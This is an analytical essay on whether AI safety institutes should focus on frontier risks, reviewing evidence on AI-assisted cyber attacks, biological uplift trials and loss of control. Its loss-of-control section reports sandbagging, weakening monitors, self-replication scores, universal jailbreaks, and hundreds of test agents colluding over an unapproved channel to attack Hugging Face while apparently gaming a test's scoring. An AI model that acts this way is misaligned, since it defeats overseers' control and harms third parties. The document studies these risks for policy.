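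Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. ITPro describes these as attacks reported to the NCSC. Reports can rise faster than attacks, because an organisation that has just read about AI hacking is more likely to look for signs of it and report them. The comparison also gives no totals, so it would hold whether attacks rose from 2 to 10 or from 200 to 1,000.

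The best-known recent case is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people in Britain. The department detected the incident on the night of 26 November and took several services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that anyone had compromised personal data.

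Whether AI played a part is still under investigation. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham changed his wording within a single answer. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, but ended with "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The Prime Minister's Office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. The government has not identified the attackers or the tools, and Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself.

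The attack's speed is a reasonable clue that AI was involved, but human hackers have long used automatic tools that work quickly without it. Even if investigators establish that the attackers used a model, the attackers might have been able to do the same without one. Until investigators settle that question, the case is better evidence that a large department's defences were weak than that frontier models have made attacks more dangerous.

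The NCSC also expects AI-powered malware will very probably be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The forecast is an extrapolation from trends in tests and reported attacks. It concerns only one part of an attack, the malware, so it could come true without a disaster.

### Biological and chemical weapons

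UK AISI tested people with doctorates in biology or chemistry, or equivalent professional experience, on more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models outscored the biologists in early 2024 and the chemists in the third quarter of that year. By late 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, or about 61% compared with their 38%.

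The institute also tested *troubleshooting*, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. This is closer to what a beginner needs, since textbooks rarely cover every mistake. In biology, the best models scored roughly 83%, compared with 44% for experts. In mid-2025 a model also beat experts for the first time at giving advice based on photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria, which could help someone who can't describe the problem in words.

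In other tests, models wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. From late 2024, models could write protocols that passed the institute's threshold for feasibility. AI graders scored the protocols, and the institute checked a selection in a real laboratory. Models still struggled with some longer design tasks, where they could find the right pieces of genetic information but not put them in the right order.

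None of this shows uplift, because a model can give excellent advice that a beginner fails to follow. A UK AISI experiment came closer by asking non-experts to write a protocol for a procedure with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20 of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 of 100 succeeded with a model. That is a large effect, but participants only had to write the protocol, so the result doesn't show whether they could carry it out.

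#### The trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the language models then available. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The primary outcome was how many participants completed the core sequence. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't pick a flattering outcome afterwards.

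Hardly anyone finished. In the group with models 5.2% did, against 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what a large uplift would produce. The models looked more helpful on single tasks. Their users did better on four of the five, and the biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though that difference also fell just short of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

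With about 76 people in each group and so few finishing, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the completion rate more than tripled, to about 22%. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it isn't good evidence that the models made no difference.

#### How both results can be true

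The UK AISI tests and the trial measure different things. Much laboratory skill is manual or visual, such as keeping samples clean or noticing that cells look unhealthy, and a written answer can't supply all of it. A beginner may also ask the wrong question or not realise that anything has gone wrong, and so never ask for the troubleshooting advice they need.

A trial of a long procedure can also fail to detect small gains at each step. In an invented example, a project has five steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each one, so about 8% of beginners finish. If a model raises the chance at each step to 68%, about 15% finish. The success rate nearly doubles, but with 76 people in each group, about 11 would finish with the model and 6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

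The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own laboratory studies and reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. But it gives no success rate for a comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without one. It also reports that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped them, but patient and motivated people probably also ask more questions, and they would do better with any source of help.

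Newer work supports the idea that the obstacle is moving from computer work to laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared beginners with and without models on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners did not get the most out of them. If so, uplift could grow as people learn to use models well, even if the models do not improve.

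Both studies appeared in early 2026, and no one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models released since. So the best experiment on biological uplift tested models that are now well over a year old, and its participants were beginners working alone for a few weeks. A real attacker might have some training, several helpers and much more time, all of which could make a model more useful. The attacker would also need to obtain materials, make enough of the agent and spread it, which the trial did not test.

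Someone seeking a dangerous answer also has to get past the model's safeguards. UK AISI has found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested. It needed 10 minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another model released six months later. A task that takes experts seven hours would be a serious obstacle for most beginners. The best-defended models are therefore harder to misuse than their knowledge scores suggest, but this is not true of open-weight models, one of which the institute broke in about 20 minutes.

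There is less evidence on chemical weapons. The institute's question tests cover chemistry, and models improved there too, but the trial was about biology. Applying its result to chemistry means assuming that the same practical difficulties exist there, which is plausible, but no comparable experiment has shown it.

### Loss of control

Researchers can study loss of control by asking whether a model has the skills to escape oversight, whether it shows any tendency to use them, and whether its developers could stop it. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model may be able to copy itself to another computer but never try to.

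UK AISI tests whether AI systems can *self-replicate*, or make working copies of themselves. On 11 of its tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The best scores in late 2025 were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for renting computing power, 46% for starting a copy there and 70% for keeping it running.

To escape in the real world, a model would have to complete all of these steps in a row. A model that matched the best score on every step would do so about 22% of the time, if the steps were independent. This rough figure is too high, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would also have to avoid detection throughout. The AI Security Institute thought that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. But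 those scores are now a year old, and models' scores on the institute's cyber tests have risen greatly since then.

Another worrying skill is *sandbagging*, or doing badly in a test on purpose. A model that sandbagged could pass a safety test and show its dangerous abilities later. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model had sandbagged without being told to. It found no model whose written reasoning mentioned a plan to underperform. In a few cases, however, models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently.

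This is reassuring only if the monitoring works. The institute tested some detectors based on a model's written reasoning and others based on its internal activity. Both kinds became less accurate with a larger model on a more complicated task, partly because deliberate failure looks much like a genuine mistake. Finding no sandbagging is therefore decent evidence that models weren't doing it clumsily, but much weaker evidence that they weren't doing it carefully.

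An experiment that the AI Security Institute described in April 2026 adds to this worry. Its staff placed an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program can see and do. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It didn't escape, but an agent that can learn this much about a test may also be able to tell when it is being tested.

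#### The incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many AI agents. According to the report OpenAI published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible came on 20 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

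This incident is better evidence that developers can fail to contain their own systems than any laboratory score. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a week passed before OpenAI traced the cause. The standard tests of self-replication and sandbagging cover one model at a time, so they would not have revealed what hundreds of agents might do together.

The incident is less clear evidence about the agents' aims. They were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had encouraged them to break into things, though not into this target. METR thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. That looks more like cheating on a test than trying to escape human control. Such behaviour can still be dangerous, because a break-in can harm its victims whatever its purpose. But this case doesn't prove that AI systems will come to seek power for its own sake.

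The incident also meets only part of the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and were not stopped promptly, but OpenAI contained them once it found out. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website in September is a similar case. Nobody has documented an AI system that kept running for long against the efforts of the people responsible for it.

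No one outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. In a letter of 4 September, published on the UK Parliament's website, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether these were adequate. Without a duty to report, the public learns only of the incidents that companies disclose or that victims notice. It also doesn't know how many tests ended without incident, and three incidents in a thousand tests would be more alarming than three in ten million.

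#### The letter of 29 November

In their letter to the prime minister, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, also discussed *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next generation, and the directors said the prospect of this happening without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times).

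They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence that the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They therefore warned that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than oversight, though they called this highly uncertain.

The letter's claims differ widely in how well they are supported. People can already observe that companies use AI to build AI. The jailbreaks and the failure to contain the agents in July also show some of the limits of safety techniques. The lack of evidence that these techniques will work on stronger systems is a real gap, but it doesn't show that they will fail. The claim that AI capabilities will advance faster than the ability to control them is a forecast, which depends on AI research continuing to speed up as machines do more of it.

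There are serious arguments for and against that forecast. The doubling times for cyber tasks have shortened, and models that can work for hours on software would probably be of some use in AI research, which is largely software work. But hacking tasks have a clear end point, so a model can check whether it has succeeded and try again. Research also involves choosing worthwhile questions and waiting for expensive experiments, and progress in hacking may be weak evidence of progress in either. Oversight could also improve, since the same models can help people monitor other models. The disagreement is mainly about whether some part of the research that machines can't speed up will hold back the rest, which can't be determined from cyber scores.

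Burnham told the committee that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", a firmer claim than the directors had made, although he also read out their admission of uncertainty. A head of government may well decide to act on a possibility that his advisers can't quantify. But the letter is a considered judgement by people with unusual access to models rather than a measurement, and it shouldn't be counted as independent evidence alongside the test results because it rests partly on them.

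The table gives the strongest evidence for each risk and the findings that would most change its assessment.

| Risk | Best evidence | Main weakness | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Task lengths that double in months, and the first complete run of a 32-step simulated attack in 2026 (AI Security Institute; ITPro) | The simulated network had no active defenders, and AI's role in the DWP attack is still under investigation | *More worrying:* forensic proof that an agent broke into a well-defended network alone. *Less worrying:* repeated failure in ranges with active defenders |
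| Biological and chemical weapons | A randomised laboratory trial with 153 beginners, which found no significant difference in completion (Hong and colleagues) | It used models of mid-2025, very few people finished, and it did not cover chemistry | *More worrying:* a clear gain in completed work in a larger trial with current models. *Less worrying:* a precise estimate close to zero in such a trial |
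| Loss of control | The July 2026 attack by agents under test, which OpenAI traced a week later (METR) | It came from a test of hacking, nobody knows how common such incidents are, and the larger danger is a forecast | *More worrying:* a system that keeps running despite attempts to stop it. *Less worrying:* safety techniques that keep working on much more capable models |

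## The argument for concentrating on frontier risks

The argument for devoting most of an institute's staff and budget to frontier risks has five premises, and someone can accept any one of them while doubting the others.

1. *Preparation:* some harms from frontier models could be so large or so hard to reverse that a state has to prepare before they occur.
2. *Warning:* dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models, so testing those models buys time.
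3. *State advantage:* a government has things that companies and universities lack, such as classified knowledge of threats and the standing to ask developers for access.
4. *Coverage:* existing regulators already deal with ordinary harms.
5. *Concentration:* a small body achieves more by doing a few things.

On this argument, an AI safety institute should concentrate on severe risks from the most capable models. UK AISI chooses its work in roughly this way. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI particularly worsens it, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deal with it.

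### Preparing for harms that haven't happened

Governments usually learn from harm after it happens. After a few train crashes, for example, investigators know what went wrong and engineers change the signals. That method fails when a single event could kill thousands of people, or when nobody can undo the cause, such as a released pathogen or published model weights. A state then has to act on a forecast, and forecasts about AI are unreliable. The public evidence is fairly good for cyber attacks but much thinner for biological weapons and loss of control. Ball supports state testing, but he notes in Hyperdimensional that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare and that nobody knows what it will mean for an AI system to have catastrophic potential. He thinks it may not mean much.

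One alarming forecast has already been partly tested. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators expected disaster if criminals got hold of it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights. By then, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable hacking skills from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. So many critical software flaws were then disclosed that people spoke of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word. He writes that technology companies are working extra hard to keep people safe, but that public infrastructure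 mostly isn't going down.

Lambert is right that failed predictions of disaster should count against the people who made them. But a few months without a disaster is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in decades, and the preparation premise doesn't need a disaster to be likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost £100 billion and that UK AISI's work cuts the chance of it by a tenth. The institute's £66 million a year is then worth spending if the yearly chance is above 0.66%, or about 1 in 150. But the assumed one-tenth reduction is as speculative as the probability. The same calculation would justify preparing for almost anything someone can describe as catastrophic, so a state needs evidence that at least the first steps towards the harm are possible.

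The evidence on cyber attacks got stronger on 1 December 2026, when UK AISI published results from a new simulated network called Zero Energy. Zero Energy had serious defences and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the range that Mythos Preview completed in April. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

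The result has major limitations. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test still provides enough evidence for a state to plan for severe cyber attacks. There is no comparable evidence for an engineered pandemic, so the case for preparing for one rests much more on how bad the outcome would be.

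### How much warning frontier tests give

Advance notice makes it easier to prepare for dangerous AI abilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time". While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses. Once open models catch up, anyone can download a model with a similar ability but without the closed models' safeguards.

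Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, they judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution worked, and the vulnerabilities that defenders found were not necessarily repaired. Still, in this case a capability appeared first in a closed model and defenders used the interval.

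One objection is that the interval is short. The lag UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 was four to seven months, depending on the test. On 70 separate hacking tasks, the model did about as well as closed models four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes a senior UK AISI official who put the lag at five to seven months.

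The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open models were on average four months behind closed models in general ability between January and May 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months. On cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

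An institute also needs time to run its tests, check the results and tell the people who can act on them. The table is based on the assumption that the institute gets the model on release day and takes two months for these steps.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Left after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months | 2 months |
| AISI | A long simulated attack | Almost 7 months | Almost 5 months |
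| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter count) | 2 months (4) |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months | 4–5 months |

Access a month before release would give the institute an extra month on every row. But the work can take longer. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported, and UK AISI published the Zero Energy result about three months later. If open models are four to seven months behind, the public warning came one to four months before an open model might match the result, though ministers may well have heard earlier. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it. An institute that starts building a test only when a danger appears could use up open models' whole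 lag before it has a result.

Whether two to five months is enough time depends on the defence. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need years, and two months is very little time to develop a vaccine. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

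The estimates disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. It has narrowed since 2025 on UK AISI's tests, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI thought that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch adds that companies sometimes don't release their best models, so an institute that can test those may get more warning than the table suggests.

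Some dangers don't start at the frontier. A criminal who wants to send a million fraudulent messages needs a cheap model more than a highly capable one. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 but estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one. At those prices, a criminal could run about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. A frontier test might reveal a skill when it first appears, but not when it becomes cheap enough for mass use. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year, so an institute would have to retest older abilities as their price falls.

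Many agents working together are a harder case. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because attackers combine models with tools and other software. The cooperation among agents in the Hugging Face break-in supports this. An institute could test agents in groups instead. If each agent cost as much as a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, a group of 1,200 like OpenAI's would cost about $200,000, which UK AISI could afford occasionally. But less capable models might also be dangerous in large numbers, in which case it would be a mistake to test the most capable model first.

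The warning premise therefore holds fairly well for tasks that require a single highly capable model, such as breaking into a hardened network. It is much weaker for dangers that depend on the price or number of models.

### What a government can add

Even if frontier models should be tested, the state needn't do it. UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, while developers employ many more specialists and own the computers on which the models run. Private evaluators also test models. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and reported successful multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violations of instructions. UK AISI itself built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company.

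The state made a different contribution to that range through the NCSC, which helped review its security design. The NCSC is part of British intelligence and sees attacks that companies never hear of. UK AISI also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and other national security bodies to learn which threats are real. A private firm could hire better hackers but would struggle to find out what a hostile government is planning. The state's advantage is probably largest for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the knowledge is secret, and smaller for ordinary hacking, which private firms see every day.

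A government's standing to ask for access to a model matters only when the developer can refuse. Anyone can download the open-weight model GLM-5.3, so a state institute has no special access to it. Governments also have less say over open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework includes cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

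The remaining reason for a state body to do this work is its independence. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's own protected models. That may be accurate, but Anthropic was comparing its product with a rival's. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic alone. An American agency may have its own reasons to be hard on a Chinese model, which is an argument for having more than one institute. A state body can provide this independent check without outspending the developers, as long as it has enough skill to catch a bad test and no product to sell.

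### Leaving ordinary harms to existing regulators

An institute that concentrates on frontier risks leaves other harms from AI for someone else to address. Araujo and colleagues accept that division because they think frontier risks need a dedicated body, given how fast advanced models change and how much governments have to catch up on.

But a regulator can have legal responsibility for a harm without being able to detect it. A financial regulator may have all the powers it needs over a bank's lending but no staff who can examine the model that makes the decisions. Figueiredo reports that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI in June 2026. Such regulators have more money and technical staff than most, so a small employment or housing agency is probably less able to detect these harms.

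An Australian reader who commented on Ball's essay suggested that regulators hire specialist testing firms themselves, with the institute advising them and stepping in only for industries critical to national security. This would keep the institute's work narrow while still getting regulators the help they need, provided they have a budget and know enough to judge what they are buying. If they don't, advising them becomes a substantial part of the institute's work. If twenty regulators each needed one specialist for half the year, they would take up ten full-time staff, a tenth of an institute with 100.

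Some harms also have no regulator clearly responsible for them. UK AISI already works on criminal misuse with the Home Office and the police. It asks models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, then uses another model to grade how much help they gave. No regulator of banks or telephone companies would examine how a general-purpose chatbot answers such requests. The coverage premise is the least secure of the five because it holds for some regulators and not others, so a government has to check each regulator before relying on the premise.

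### What concentration buys

The Australian reader also thought that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a serious test takes ten specialists five months, as Zero Energy might have done, or 50 person-months. A body of 100 people that covers five subjects has 20 people on each and can finish a test in two and a half months. If the same body covers 20 subjects, it has five people on each and needs ten months, by which time open models may have caught up. This assumes that the work divides neatly, which it rarely does. Either way, the body finishes the same number of tests in the long run, but it finishes each one sooner if it covers fewer subjects. That speed matters a great deal for frontier models and much less for a harm that changes slowly, such as unfair hiring.

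A narrow institute, however, may overlook problems that don't fit its categories. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that institutes specialise too much and may neglect fairness, bias or national competitiveness. Ball, who doesn't support a broad safety agenda, also thinks the AI safety community concentrates on certain risks "to the near-total exclusion of others". Specialists can miss problems even within their own subject, as happened with the cooperating agents at OpenAI.

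An institute can reduce this danger by keeping a few people free to look for new problems. UK AISI's six risk areas already extend beyond frontier risks, and it says the list may change. It has begun exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The concentration premise is a persuasive argument for working on few subjects, but the reason to choose frontier risks in particular has to come from the other premises.

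### The argument under each reading of "frontier risk"

The argument depends on what "frontier risk" means. On the capability reading, it covers whatever the strongest models can do. The argument then relies mainly on the premise that studying these models gives early warning of what other models will do later, and the state's access to unreleased models supports it further. It doesn't strictly need the premise about preparing for catastrophe, but without that premise, public funding may be hard to justify if the new capabilities are harmless. This version is most vulnerable to a shrinking lag between the strongest models and the rest.

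If "frontier risks" means the most severe risks, the argument depends mainly on the preparation premise, and classified knowledge becomes the state's main advantage. The warning premise applies only to grave dangers that first appear in frontier models. An institute that consistently prioritized severity would have to keep testing old open-weight models, and perhaps large groups of weak models. The argument therefore supports concentrating on catastrophic risks more than it supports concentrating on new models.

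If concentrating on frontier risks means examining models and leaving products to other bodies, the most important premise is that those bodies can cover the products. This division of work would make sense even if no model could cause a catastrophe, because one expert team can examine a model that thousands of firms use. It fails where regulators can't examine the products, or where agents make it hard to separate the model from the product.

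A risk must be both grave and new at the frontier for the preparation and warning arguments to jointly support focusing on it. Autonomous cyber attack currently fits that description best.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments, including Australia's, have no leading domestic AI company to test. Australia is still exposed to frontier risks, and an OpenAI model hacked one of its government websites in September 2026. The case for preparing therefore applies there as much as in Britain. The state's advantage is smaller, because Australia has less influence over American developers and may depend on allies for access to their models. The relevant measure is *additionality*, the part of a result that would not have happened without the institute's work.

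Australia could *duplicate* the British and American tests. The runs are cheap (UK AISI estimated $46 for a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2), and nobody needs permission to test an open model. But building another range like Zero Energy would take months and mostly confirm what UK AISI had already found. Some repetition is useful because tests contain mistakes, such as the misconfigured router, but a second team could look for those by checking the existing range.

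A government could *rely on an ally*, which costs almost nothing, but the ally chooses its own priorities and can stop sharing. The American institute stopped publishing assessments in June on the White House's orders, but published one of GLM-5.3 in September, so other governments can't easily predict what they will receive.

*Pooling* lets institutes share the work of building tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They used a university's set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from helping with attacks. If three institutes each build one range and share it, each has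 three ranges after building only one. However, a flaw in a shared test misleads every institute that uses it.

Finally, a small institute could *specialise* in something that others are unlikely to do. For Australia, this might mean testing how well its own electricity and water companies would withstand the attacks that UK AISI has simulated. Singapore took a related course when it gave the work to its existing Digital Trust Centre, which started in 2022 with $37 million, according to Araujo and colleagues. They also point out that people in India care most about how AI will affect health, education and farming, which no foreign institute is likely to study for India.

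For Australia, a mix of pooling and specialising seems sensible. It can send staff to help with British tests under the May 2026 agreement, run open models itself on shared ranges, and put the rest of its effort into turning the findings into advice for Australian regulators and infrastructure companies. The five premises show that somebody should concentrate on testing frontier models, and quickly, but not that every country's institute should do so.

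## The argument for a wider remit

People who want a wider remit for AI safety institutes object that frontier model tests leave out people whom AI already harms and dangers that appear only once a company builds a product on a model. They rarely object to the testing itself. They also suspect that developers have shaped what officials count as a serious risk, and that the public has had too little say in it. In Britain, much of the dispute goes back to a government decision in February 2025.

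### What the British institute gave up and took on

When ministers launched the institute in 2023, they wanted it to study every kind of AI risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

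Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. In a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on. The institute's first evaluations, in 2024, partly support him, since they covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and jailbreaks. The government seems to have dropped a promise of future work more than an existing programme.

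Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" by the cut and couldn't tell whether any plan remained for dealing with bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In his statement, Kyle pointed to two other programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on reducing discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely.

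| Subject | Position after February 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Removed | UK government |
| Freedom of speech | Removed | UK government |
| Cyber attacks, dangerous science, autonomous systems | Kept | AISI |
| Criminal misuse | Added: fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | UK government |
| Societal resilience | Added in 2025: overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs, effects on jobs and markets | AISI |
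| Human influence | On the research agenda: persuasion, manipulation, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots | AISI |

The resulting boundary is a little odd. AISI plans to study how a chatbot's bad health advice affects a user's wellbeing, but it leaves to others the case of a bank's model that refuses someone a loan because of her ethnicity. Misinformation has partly returned under another heading, because the societal resilience researchers plan to track the mass spread of AI-generated content. The agenda doesn't list how many people work on each subject.

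### People whom AI harms now

Fraud, sexual images made without consent and unfair automated decisions already hurt people, and a state can see this without relying on forecasts. If an institute has some of the country's best AI specialists, it seems perverse to reserve them for disasters that may never happen. But the strength of this argument depends on how much harm is being done and how much of it is due to AI. AI's share is much clearer for some harms than for others.

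Sexual imagery is the harm most firmly linked to AI. A generated image exists because somebody used a generator, although photo editing already made similar abuse possible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the British Parliament, highlighted sexualised images of women and girls in its September 2026 report on AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed such images in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay of March 2024. With other researchers, they had estimated the *marginal risk* of open models, meaning the risk these add to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. They judged it substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery but low for finding software flaws automatically. Models have since completed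 simulated attacks on whole networks, which undermines the second judgement, but nothing comparable has undermined the first.

The link is weaker for fraud. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) describes voice cloning as "already enabling widespread fraud", but victims often can't tell a cloned voice from a good impersonator, and a national total for fraud would not separate the two. Even a perfect count of frauds using cloned voices would overstate AI's part, because some would have succeeded without cloning. Suppose, with invented figures, that telephone fraudsters steal £100 million in a year, £30 million of it with cloned voices. If 25 of every 100 cloned calls succeed, and 20 would have succeeded anyway, then AI accounts for a fifth of the £30 million, or £6 million. It would account for more if cloning lets criminals make calls they would not otherwise have made.

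Automated discrimination is hard to count for a different reason. Many of the people affected never find out what happened. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, witnesses told the human rights committee that individuals often don't know AI played a part in a decision about them, or that they can challenge it. Oliver Marsh works at AlgorithmWatch, which tracks harmful automated decisions about welfare payments, credit scores, police reports and education. He notes in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that these decisions often affect people with little power to fight back. When investigators do examine a system, they can measure the gap between groups quite precisely, but they then have to ask whether the officials it replaced were any fairer. The system may also be a simple scoring formula with no frontier model in it.

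Marsh, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the committee's press release all describe these harms as current, but none of them gives a total. The great advantage of basing policy on present harms is that they can be counted, so the lack of a total weakens the comparison with frontier risks, though it doesn't cast doubt on the harms themselves.

Defenders of a narrow institute can accept all of this and still ask what the institute would add, because other regulators are supposed to cover these harms. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The British institute's remit also already partly covers two of the three harms. Its criminal misuse team covers fraud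 and explores ways to stop abusers making sexual images of children, though the announcement did not mention such images of adults.

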